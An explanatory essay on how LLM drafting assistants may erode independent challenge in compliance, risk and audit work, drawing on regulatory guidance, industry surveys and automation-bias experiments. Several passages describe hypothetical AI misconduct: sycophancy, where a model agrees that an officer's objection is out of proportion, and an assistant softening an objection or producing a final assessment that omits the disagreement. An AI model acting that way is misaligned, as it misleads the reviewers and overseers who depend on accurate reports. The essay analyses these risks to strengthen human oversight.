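# AI assistance and the erosion of dissent in risk and compliance functions

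## What is independent challenge, and how could an AI assistant weaken it?

Independent challenge is an objection, question or refusal by someone who formed a view separately from the people under review and who can influence the outcome. Banks, companies, public bodies and AI laboratories employ risk managers, compliance officers, auditors, security reviewers and safety reviewers to provide it. These people work in oversight functions, which are units that check the work or decisions of others. Many now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce drafts, summaries, answers and assessments in ordinary language. The worry is that a reviewer who starts from an LLM's draft no longer forms a separate view, even though the organisation chart has not changed.

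Organisations employ people to disagree because those closest to a decision usually want it to go ahead. They have put work into it, and their targets may depend on it. Dissent means openly disagreeing with a prevailing view or a proposed decision. A person who dissents can lose colleagues' goodwill, while the whole organisation benefits. Making dissent someone's job reduces that risk and gives them time to examine the decision. The need is greater in good times. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), written for US banks, describes independent checking as important in benign conditions, when estimates of risk "can become overly optimistic".

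Suppose a bank's payments department wants to hire an outside company to process customer documents. A compliance officer can approve the supplier, set conditions or refuse, and the department wants a signature by Friday. The file runs to several hundred pages and contains the supplier's questionnaire answers and accounts, a security certificate, a draft contract and a list of subcontractors. An LLM has drafted a four-page risk assessment from the file, which rates the supplier "medium" and recommends approval. The certificate covers only the supplier's own offices, but a subcontractor in another country will store the customer data. The draft lists the certificate as a strength without mentioning its scope.

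### Who objects, and what gives the objection weight

Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In the IIA's 2020 version, the first line, here the payments department, provides products and services and manages the risks that come with them. The second line, here the compliance officer, offers expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their work. Its staff might later pull a sample of supplier files and ask how the officer reached each rating. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023) uses much the same division in its standards for large national banks, with separate roles for front line units, independent risk management and internal audit.

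Internal audit is more independent than the second line. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit and can meet that person without managers present, and internal auditors decline to give assurance on activities they have recently run. Second-line staff may report directly to the board, but the IIA describes their roles as "never fully independent from management" because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. The compliance officer and the head of payments may well answer to the same executives. Supervisors are aware of this problem, and the Federal Reserve addresses the independence of compliance staff separately in a letter on compliance risk at large banks.

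The IIA replaced the 2020 text with a new version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new version keeps the core structure and covers coordination in more detail, including shared planning and shared risk information. Sharing can expose gaps and reduce duplicate work. But if the lines share one LLM's summary of the file, internal audit may miss the certificate for the same reason the officer did. When two reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and the second check adds less protection than it seems to.

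Bank supervisors call objection that works "effective challenge". The 2011 guidance SR 11-7 made the phrase standard in US banking. It concerned quantitative models, such as those that estimate loan losses, and the Federal Reserve defined effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. This depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". Incentives meant, among other things, that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. Competence meant knowing enough to find its faults, and influence meant that somebody would then fix them. The phrase is also used beyond models, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, lists it with tone from the top, accountability and incentives in its guidance on risk culture.

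On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and restates its conditions as expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. Independence replaces "incentives", and the other two conditions are nearly unchanged. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank structures its risk function.

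The new guidance gives the compliance officer little direct help. It is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to set controls for such tools through its own risk management. An LLM that drafts supplier assessments therefore falls outside the document that defines effective challenge for US banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers must resolve many of their concerns about AI themselves.

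### Names for the ways judgement slips

Professional scepticism is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* (2026), a preprint about the four largest UK audit firms, uses a distinction from earlier research between sceptical judgment and sceptical action. An auditor may recognise a risk and still fail to ask for more evidence or confront management. Similarly, the compliance officer can doubt the certificate and sign anyway.

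Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it is usually right. After forty sound drafts from the assistant, the officer reads the next one more quickly. This is partly reasonable because attention is limited and most drafts deserve the trust, but the habit fails when a draft contains an error that a careful reading would have caught.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Clapton (2024), in *When Computer Says No*, quotes a definition of it as the tendency to "disregard or not search for contradictory information" once people accept a computer's answer as correct. A reviewer who does not search can make an error of omission, missing a problem the machine did not flag. For example, an officer never checks the certificate's scope because the draft does not mention it. Disregarding contradictory information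 leads to an error of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice. Here the officer reads the scope and sees that it excludes the subcontractor, but keeps the "medium" rating because it was in the draft.

Sycophancy is a fault of the model, the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. An officer who types "this supplier looks fine, doesn't it?" may get a different answer from one who asks what is wrong with the supplier. When sycophancy combines with automation bias, the model repeats the officer's own first impression and it looks like outside confirmation.

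Groupthink is a group's drift toward agreement at the expense of weighing alternatives. If a committee reviews the supplier and every member has read the same LLM summary, they may agree before anyone has opened the file. Psychologists studied groupthink long before LLMs existed, but whether an AI assistant speeds it up or interrupts it is still an open question.

### The supplier review in five steps

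For a challenge to work, the officer has to notice a problem, form a view, state it, hold to it under pressure, and get the objection recorded and acted on. An assistant can help or hinder the officer at each step, but help with the early steps does little good if the objection fails at a later one.

AI has the clearest advantage in noticing things. An officer with a dozen open cases will not read every page of each, but an LLM can process them all and compare the address on the certificate with the addresses on the subcontractor list. In auditing, AI can likewise analyse every transaction in a set of accounts and flag the unusual ones. However, a draft also steers attention. An officer who started with the file might well have checked what the certificate covered. The draft presents the certificate as a strength, so an officer who reads it first has less reason to check.

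To form an independent view, the officer needs to weigh the file before seeing an answer, and a draft that comes first prevents this. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* describes how an AI system's first draft can become "a powerful anchor", a starting point from which later judgment moves too little. The officer then edits the draft instead of judging the file, adding a few conditions but leaving the rating alone. Commit-first review can change this by having the officer record a rating before seeing the draft. Any difference between the two ratings is then a reason to return to the file.

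Even when the officer sees the gap, many objections stall because the officer lacks the time or the words to make them. An LLM can turn a half-formed worry into a paragraph that cites the contract clause and the page of the certificate. A junior officer writing to a head of department may badly need that help. But rewriting can also weaken an objection. An LLM may turn "We should not sign until the subcontractor holds a certificate" into a suggestion that the bank consider further assurance in due course, which a busy reader will take as approval.

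On Thursday the head of payments answers that the supplier already serves three other banks and that delay will cost money. An LLM may have written the answer, since fluent rebuttals now take little effort to produce. The officer can use the assistant to test each claim against the file, but if the officer asks whether the objection is perhaps out of proportion, a sycophantic model will agree that it is. The department can also use the draft to argue that the assessment came out at "medium" and that the officer is alone in disagreeing. The same preprint warns about this kind of selective use, in which managers accept the outputs that support a conclusion they prefer and override the others. The output looks independent even when people with a stake in the result chose its data and thresholds.

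Persisting with an objection may achieve nothing by itself. Clapton describes a pattern familiar from newspaper consumer columns, in which a company demands money, the customer replies that the person in question is dead or never had an account, and the company repeats the demand. Inside a bank, an assistant could keep an objection from being ignored in this way by logging it, writing it into the contract and reminding someone when a deadline passes. It could also produce a polished final assessment that leaves out the disagreement, so that later readers would not know anyone had objected. Public reporting by audit firms has a related weakness. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* found that the 2024 transparency reports of the UK's four largest firms all made an explicit commitment to human responsibility. However, explanations that would let an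 outsider reconstruct how an AI output affected an audit judgment were among the least consistent disclosures. A single researcher coded the reports, and the coding covers only what firms publish, so their internal records may be better or worse.

### Three views of the assistant

The argument that AI will erode challenge rests mainly on the first two steps. Clapton argues that users trust a system more as it becomes more sophisticated, and that its perceived reliability lowers their vigilance. If so, better models will not solve the problem, because the officer has less reason to look for errors as they become rarer. Clapton's main example is the British Post Office scandal, which began in 1999 and lasted 16 years. More than 900 people who ran local post offices were wrongfully prosecuted after excessive reliance on a computer system. The case shows how much harm can follow when an institution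 believes its computer over the people who object. It is weaker evidence about AI assistants, because the system was not an LLM advising a reviewer. Clapton also mentions revelations of a cover-up, so misplaced trust in a machine may be only part of the explanation.

Others expect AI to strengthen challenge because human reviewers skim long files, get tired and think about their next promotion. An LLM can cover the whole file and has no career to protect. The OCC (2026) takes a moderate form of this position. In a framework for bank examiners, it calls AI "super intelligence" and states that, with adequate controls, the technology can strengthen risk management and free skilled staff for more valuable work. The agency prepared the framework with AI assistance, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. An assistant could also act as devil's advocate, a person or program assigned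 to argue against the prevailing view. Clapton gives the example of Project Bluebird, an air traffic control project whose partners have considered an assistant that would prompt controllers to ask whether they are making the right decision. This use was proposed, with no results yet.

The conditions for effective challenge show the limits of this second argument. An LLM may well have the expertise. Its independence is less certain, because a model without a career can still be sycophantic, and the department that wants the supplier may have written the model's instructions. It has no standing. It cannot withhold a signature or ask for a private meeting with the board, so its objection counts only if a person takes it up.

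On the third view, the effect depends on how the organisation arranges the work. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* reviews research that gives this view some support. In some studies people reject useful algorithms after seeing them err, while in others they prefer algorithmic advice. One bank might have its officer rate the supplier first and then use the LLM to look for gaps. Another might give its officer a finished draft to approve. Both would have a "human in the loop", which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains as review and approval before anyone uses an output. The term, which also recurs in legal duties on human review, does not distinguish between the two arrangements.

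A bank also might not treat the drafting tool as a serious risk. The OCC suggests grading AI uses by their consequences, the agency they transfer and the degree of human oversight. It says a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That is sensible for payments, but the same reasoning could put the supplier review assistant in a low tier with light controls, even though its draft shapes the judgement of the person who serves as the control. A bank that gave more weight to the consequences of a bad supplier might grade the assistant higher.

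The third view is hard to test because almost any finding is compatible with "it depends". It becomes useful only when its holders say in advance which arrangements should preserve challenge, and then check whether reviewers who work that way catch more bad drafts and maintain more of their objections. They also have to account for the extra time these arrangements can take, since an officer who reads the file before opening the draft loses much of the time the bank bought the assistant to save.

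## How are risk and compliance staff using language models, and do they check the output?

Compliance leaders value AI mainly because it saves time. In Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) of 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit, 84% said AI had made their department more efficient. Far fewer, 49%, said decision-making had become "better and faster", which the report's chart shortens to "faster decisions". It is unclear whether these leaders meant that decisions were better or only faster, and the difference matters because a quicker review can be a worse one.

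KonaAI sells software that screens company data for signs of fraud and corruption. Most surveys in this field have a sponsor with something to sell, and nearly all rely on people describing their own workplace. They are fair evidence of what staff use and worry about, but much weaker evidence of whether anybody's judgement has changed.

### Which tasks, and how many teams

In 2026 the compliance software company NAVEX asked organisations where they used AI. *What AI exposure means for Compliance roles* reports that training was the most common use, at 42%, followed by monitoring and surveillance (33%), programme reporting and analytics (32%), and investigations support and policy administration (29% each). Some of these uses, such as writing a quiz about the gifts policy, have little to do with independent challenge. But when a model summarises an employee's complaint, the summary can shape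 what the investigator looks for. NAVEX advises investigators to compare each summary with the original report, at a time when the median case takes 28 days to close, up from 21.

In White & Case's *Artificial intelligence in the compliance function*, the main uses are closer to the supplier review: summarising and reviewing documents, and helping with risk assessments and regulatory updates. Compliance Week and konaAI report that nearly 40% of companies use AI for risk assessment and monitoring, but that figure is probably too high. For every task they report, the shares of companies using AI now and planning to use it add up to about 100%: 40% and 61% for risk assessment, 20% and 80% for tariffs, and 58% and 42% for training. Respondents apparently chose between "now" and "later", and the percentages exclude those who chose neither. If so, the report is also wrong to conclude that companies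 are cutting back on AI for training, because the 42% would be companies planning to start using it.

Estimates of overall adoption vary widely. Regology's *The State of Regulatory Compliance in 2026* and Wolters Kluwer's *Unlock the possibilities of AI with a compliance mindset*, both from companies that sell regulatory products, give lower figures than NAVEX.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI |
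|---|---|---|
| NAVEX | Organisations with compliance programmes | Only 4% use none anywhere in the programme |
| Compliance Week and konaAI | 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders | 83% of organisations; about 70% of compliance teams |
| Regology | Compliance teams | 59.3% in some capacity |
| Wolters Kluwer | 148 financial institutions | 31.8% in production, 29.1% piloting |

Much of the difference comes from what the surveys ask. NAVEX counts any use at all, while Wolters Kluwer asks about AI and machine learning in production, which can include fraud models with no language model in them. Respondents also understand the terms differently. In the Compliance Week and konaAI survey, 90% of organisations using AI had generative tools "such as ChatGPT and Claude", but only 51% said they used large language models, even though both products are large language models. The figure for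 agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, is 52% in the same survey but 10.6% in a Strike Graph survey covered in BetaNews' *Organizations don't trust agentic AI when it comes to compliance*. None of these percentages can be generalised to the whole profession.

### How much output goes unchecked

Teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026), a November 2026 story in the trade publication Compliance Week. This matches a finding by Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information. EHS Today covered the same finding in October in *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), which gives the title of Enhesa's report as *The state of AI in regulatory compliance: 2026 benchmark report*. Enhesa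 surveyed 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability, and environment, health and safety at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees.

Forty percent said their teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. A compliance manager who read the guidance carefully but didn't consult a specialist in, say, Brazilian chemicals law could still have answered "often", so the figure does not necessarily mean that the guidance went unread. It also covers only questions about what the rules require, which are just part of an oversight function's work.

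Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (2026) lists the reasons respondents gave for skipping review. The most common was pressure for speed and efficiency (47%), followed by trust in the tool's accuracy (42%) and urgent regulatory deadlines (34%). Trust in the tool fits automation complacency. Respondents who gave the other two reasons might check if they had time, so a warning about overreliance would do little to help them.

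*Compliance teams risk fines when skipping AI checks* (Catugal, 2026) reports that 91% of respondents called source citations critical before acting on AI output and 88% wanted a full audit trail, but only 32% were very confident that their team could defend the logic of an AI-driven decision. A citation can even make it easier to skip the check, since a reader may take its presence as proof that the source supports the answer. For instance, the supplier draft's mention of the security certificate was accurate but misleading.

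Managers also cannot see some of this work. Zimick (2026), in *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow*, writes that 36% of professionals in corporate tax, legal and compliance functions told Thomson Reuters they use AI tools their organisation has not approved. If a department does not know that staff are using a tool, it can hardly sample how well they check the output.

Bankers recognise the problem. When Wolters Kluwer (2026) asked staff at US banks what posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% named automation bias and 27% named misaligned incentives. Choosing the right controls is harder. When EY (2025) asked senior executives to pick appropriate controls for five AI-related risks, on average 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, and it has a commercial interest in low scores because it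 advises companies on such controls. A test of knowledge is still better evidence than risk officers' own reports of how prepared they feel.

### Does skipping the check cause fines?

Enhesa found that 37% of teams that skip verification entirely reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of teams that do not. Among teams that rarely or never skip expert review, 7% reported a fine, compared with 27% of all other teams. Overall, 21% of respondents (about 57) reported a fine. Gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be weak evidence of the effect of checking.

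Part of the link may come from the question itself. Enhesa counted fines among the negative outcomes tied to AI output that was "wrong or unverified", in Occupational Health & Safety's words. A team that verifies everything cannot have been fined over unverified output, and fines for unrelated lapses would not count. If respondents understood the question this way, careful teams would report fewer such fines even if regulators fined every team equally often.

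The teams also differ in ways that could affect both checking and fines. A chemicals manufacturer that sells in forty countries with a small compliance staff, for example, would face more rules and deadlines than a company that sells in two, so it would have more chances to be fined and less time for review. In Enhesa's survey, 88% said requirements had changed again before they had finished implementing the previous change. Heavy users of AI also have more output that can go wrong. Negative outcomes were more common in teams that let AI handle at least one task by itself (71%) than in other teams (47%).

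Another of Enhesa's results suggests that such differences matter a great deal. Among teams that had entered sensitive material into personal or non-corporate AI tools, 82% reported negative outcomes, compared with 9% of teams that had not. This gap is larger than the one for fines, but pasting a secret formula into a chatbot does not by itself cause an incorrect filing or a missed deadline. More likely, the teams that do it are busier, use AI more or have weaker controls in general. Respondents who admit to one lapse may also be more willing to admit to another.

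Respondents answered only once, so the survey also can't show whether a team began checking AI output before or after it was fined. A team that paid a fine in March and introduced expert review in April would count as a careful team with a fine, which would make checking look less useful than it is. A fined team looking for an explanation might blame the AI, which would have the opposite effect. To separate these possibilities, Enhesa would need to follow teams over time and count all their fines, whatever the cause, or compare similar teams before and after a new review rule.

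Still, checking may well prevent some fines, since a reviewer who catches an error in a filing removes one reason for a penalty. The survey does not measure how many fines a company would avoid by checking more. Enhesa also has an interest in the results, because its chief executive argues for combining AI with expert counsel. In the survey, 43% of respondents chose that combination as the most effective model, against 39% for AI tools alone and 4% for experts alone.

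### Pressure to adopt

Executives or boards usually drive AI adoption. In the Compliance Week and konaAI survey, executives were the main force in 48% of cases and boards in 15%. Compliance teams often have to question these people's decisions, and a team that doubts the tool must now also challenge them about the team's own methods. NAVEX found that 41% of respondents named extra responsibilities without extra resources as their biggest internal challenge. In that situation, managers may already have assigned the time AI saves to other work, leaving none for reviewing its output.

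Outside compliance, the pressure to use AI can include the threat of losing one's job. WRITER (2026), which sells AI agents to large companies, announced that 60% of companies plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI. Companies may not follow through, but an employee who hears that figure from a manager could still decide that complaining about the tool is unwise.

Companies also sometimes bypass their own checks. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, cites a report by EY's US firm in which 47% of AI decision-makers said they knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Even good reviewers cannot object to a deployment if nobody consults them. But the figure is the share of respondents who knew of at least one bypass, which could be anything from a late form to a launch the risk team had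 refused to approve. It also concerns how companies introduce AI, so it is not evidence that using AI makes reviewers more compliant.

NAVEX reports a more encouraging figure, and one of the few that can be compared with an earlier year. In 2026, 78% of respondents said compliance was somewhat or very involved in decisions about AI, up from 65% in 2025. Compliance teams seem to be included more often, but the figure doesn't show whether they can stop a decision, and "somewhat involved" could mean only that they received a copy of the plan.

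### Fear of reporting AI errors

HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten said they did not feel safe reporting such behaviour internally because they feared retaliation, but 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

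The numbers come from WRITER's annual survey of 1,200 executives and 1,200 non-technical employees who actively use AI at work (*Enterprise AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* dates the fieldwork to between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. HRreview places all the respondents in the UK, but Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds* places them across Europe and North America, and WRITER calls them global. The results should therefore not be read as describing British workplaces in particular.

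HRreview's headline goes further than its figures support. Fear doesn't always stop people from reporting, and some who feel safe still don't bother to. The published percentages also don't show how many of the 28% who saw harmful output were among the 30% who felt unsafe. The executives' 90% is hard to compare with the employees' 30%, because it is the share of executives who believed staff were comfortable, not an estimate of how many staff were. If 30% of employees felt unsafe, as many as 70% may have felt safe, so an executive who thought employees were generally comfortable could have been right about most of them.

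The survey also lacks a matching question about human errors. Employees have long feared retaliation for reporting their managers' mistakes, so we can't tell from the 30% figure whether AI makes matters worse. The sample includes only employees who use AI, which leaves out anyone who refused the tool on principle and might be the most willing to object to it.

AI could nevertheless plausibly add to the fear. According to HRreview, WRITER's report warns that employees may worry about seeming resistant to innovation. Compliance officers are expected to object to suppliers, but if they object to the AI assistant that rated a supplier, they can seem to be complaining about new technology.

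### Asking a model instead of a colleague

People often judge whether a worry is serious by mentioning it to someone else. HCAMag's *Workplace relationships hit hard by AI adoption* reports a global survey by The Adaptavist Group, a technology company, in which 32% of employees said generative AI had led them to talk less to their colleagues, and 48% said they consult AI on legal or policy issues at work.

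The second number may matter more for an oversight function. Suppose three people in the payments department each ask a chatbot whether a supplier may store customer data abroad. All three may get a sound answer, but the compliance officer never learns that the question keeps coming up. If they had phoned the officer instead, the officer might have looked harder at the supplier. Speaking less could also just mean fewer interruptions about where to find a form, and the survey does not distinguish those from lost conversations in which a colleague would have said "that doesn't sound right".

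AI can also help people speak up. Carolyn Freeman, a cyberpsychology specialist quoted by HCAMag, says employees can use it to rehearse difficult conversations without fear for their reputation. In a 2026 benchmark report cited by NAVEX, the whistleblowing service Safecall notes growing signs that employees use public AI tools to draft formal complaints. This may help a nervous person set out a concern clearly, but the tool can also change the wording or drop a detail the investigator needs.

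Organisational researchers use the term employee voice for speaking up at work with concerns or suggestions. WRITER and Adaptavist both surveyed people who had already started using AI, so neither has a baseline for employee voice. A bank could get one by giving an AI assistant to some compliance teams six months before others and recording, in both groups, how many objections staff raise, how many they withdraw under pressure and how many change a decision. Objections might fall because the assistant had helped the business fix its proposals before they reached compliance, so the bank would also need to know how many bad proposals came in and how many of them the reviewers let through.

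## Do reviewers stop looking for errors once a machine has answered?

By the early 1990s, psychologists were studying this question in controlled experiments with flight simulators. They found that people look less carefully once a machine takes over part of the monitoring, though they rarely stop looking altogether. In some experiments, people made fewer mistakes overall with the machine than without it, even though they missed more of the machine's own errors.

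Much of this is simply an attempt to save time. Suppose a careful check of a supplier draft takes half an hour. If one draft in ten contains a serious error, the officer spends about five hours on checks for each error found. If the assistant improves until only one draft in fifty contains one, that rises to 25 hours. Officers also wrongly learn from experience that the checks are unnecessary, because skipping one on a sound draft saves half an hour and does no harm. An officer with a dozen other files waiting will soon spend that time on them instead.

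### Complacency in the flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

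When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So divided attention seems to matter as much as trust. The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, so a machine that behaves the same way for long enough may cause complacency even if it is not excellent. A drafting assistant behaves this way when it produces forty sound assessments in a row.

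Later in the decade, Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, compared 40 students who had an automated aid with 40 who had none. All of them used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map, and they had to press the right button at each of 100 events. The aid announced the events, but it missed six, and at six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

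On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Because every event counted the same in this task, the gain outweighed the loss.

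The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Doubting a machine is therefore not enough to make someone check it. A compliance officer could truthfully say in a survey that LLMs make mistakes and still miss the ones in the latest draft. Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but they may have noticed the wrong instructions because they were already checking.

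### Do a second person and more accountability help?

Many organisations require a second signature on important decisions in the hope that two people will catch more errors than one would. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) tested this idea with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both students in each pair watched for events, while one flew and the other also did multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. Skitka linked this result to a general human tendency to use as little mental effort as possible.

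People often put in less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. The second student's arithmetic may also have affected the result, but a second reviewer in a bank usually has other work too. The result is less informative about internal audit, whose staff review files later and have time set aside for it.

The same experiment taught one group of students that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second that they must, and a third about automation bias and the errors it causes. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically significant, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. None of the training reduced omission errors, like overlooking the certificate's scope in the supplier review. To notice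 that a statement is missing, an officer has to search the file rather than look up a doubtful claim.

People who follow a wrong instruction when an accurate gauge is on the same screen may have read the gauge and discounted it, or they may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. They showed no general preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges.

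The students in this last study had plenty of time and only imagined the danger. Still, the result suggests that a banner telling the officer to verify the draft may do little, while showing the certificate's list of addresses next to the draft's claim about the certificate could help a good deal.

Accountability is harder to impose from outside. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found that making them accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check. If so, adding a signature box will not make reviewers more careful.

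Pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. Reviewers who say they checked something may likewise be honestly mistaken, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask compliance teams how often they review AI output.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome this. According to the review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias either. Skitka's better result for one kind of training is compatible with this, since students who had learned about the bias still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

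### Court files and fact checks with language models

Reviewing default judgments is much like a compliance officer's work. A court issues a default judgment in favour of the party that sued when the other side does not respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's reviewer is often the only person who might object.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. The researchers examined 92 requests for default judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough for refusal. Any loss of independent challenge from AI would have to be measured against this poor record.

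The researchers used the LLM GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that gave a verdict, a short explanation and quotations linked to the original page for each legal requirement. They then trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Aided students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They also correctly refused more cases. Where the amounts requested were inconsistent and the court should have reduced the judgment, unaided students caught 61% of 18 defects and aided students caught 94%. For cases that the court should have rejected outright, the rates were 73% and 82%, a difference of only one case out of 11.

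Aided students accepted wrong advice on a few cases per requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its wrong advice. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Those differences were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with students still reading the files.

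The conditions made careful reading easier than it would be at work. Students had ten minutes per case, no competing tasks and only a few hours with the tool. People in Parasuraman's simulator also did well when they had just one thing to watch. Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance could develop over weeks or months. But the unaided students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff get, so the assistant might bring a larger benefit to staff who have neither the checklist nor the extra time.

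What the assistant displays also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. The researchers then concentrated on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On these, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided workers.

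Different groups of workers saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Showing only search results and quotations worked best. This raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was correct. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for unaided workers. Workers who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. A verdict on its own caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy, so the harm seems to come mainly from adding something that makes the verdict more persuasive.

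The court assistant also gave a verdict with an explanation, yet its users improved. One likely reason is that its verdicts were right far more often than those on DeepMind's hardest sentences. If people lean toward whatever the machine recommends, their accuracy depends on how often it is right. The same display could therefore help an officer with routine suppliers but do harm on the unusual cases that most need a second look. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice, which is the idea behind commit-first review.

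DeepMind's workers also improved. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer helped with the hard sentences, and showing workers the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than giving them no assistance. A display that helps a new compliance officer may therefore make the same officer less accurate a year later. Few organisations would notice, because they usually choose a tool's layout once and test it, if at all, on new users.

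Microsoft's 2025 survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, covered office work more broadly, asking 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. According to Akgun and Toker's *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the AI's output reported more. General trust in generative AI made no significant difference. Teaching officers more about supplier risk might therefore do more good than telling them to distrust AI, although a survey in which workers rate their own thinking cannot establish that confidence caused the difference.

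According to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), the survey also found that critical thinking shifts from producing work toward verifying information, integrating answers and overseeing tasks. This may be a new role for a marketing writer, but compliance officers were already verifying other people's work. When an LLM drafts the risk assessment, it takes over part of that verification, so the officer reviews the LLM's checks and is one step further from the supplier's file.

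### What remains after 1,000 reviews

Reviewers can become less vigilant while results improve. Suppose a team rates 1,000 supplier files a year and gets 10% wrong without AI, or 100 files. An AI assistant gets 2% wrong, or 20 files. The catch rate is the share of the assistant's errors that reviewers detect.

| Arrangement | Errors before human review | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
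| Reviewers without AI | n/a | n/a | 100 |
| AI, reviewers catch 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| AI, reviewers catch 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| AI, nobody checks | 20 | 0 | 20 |

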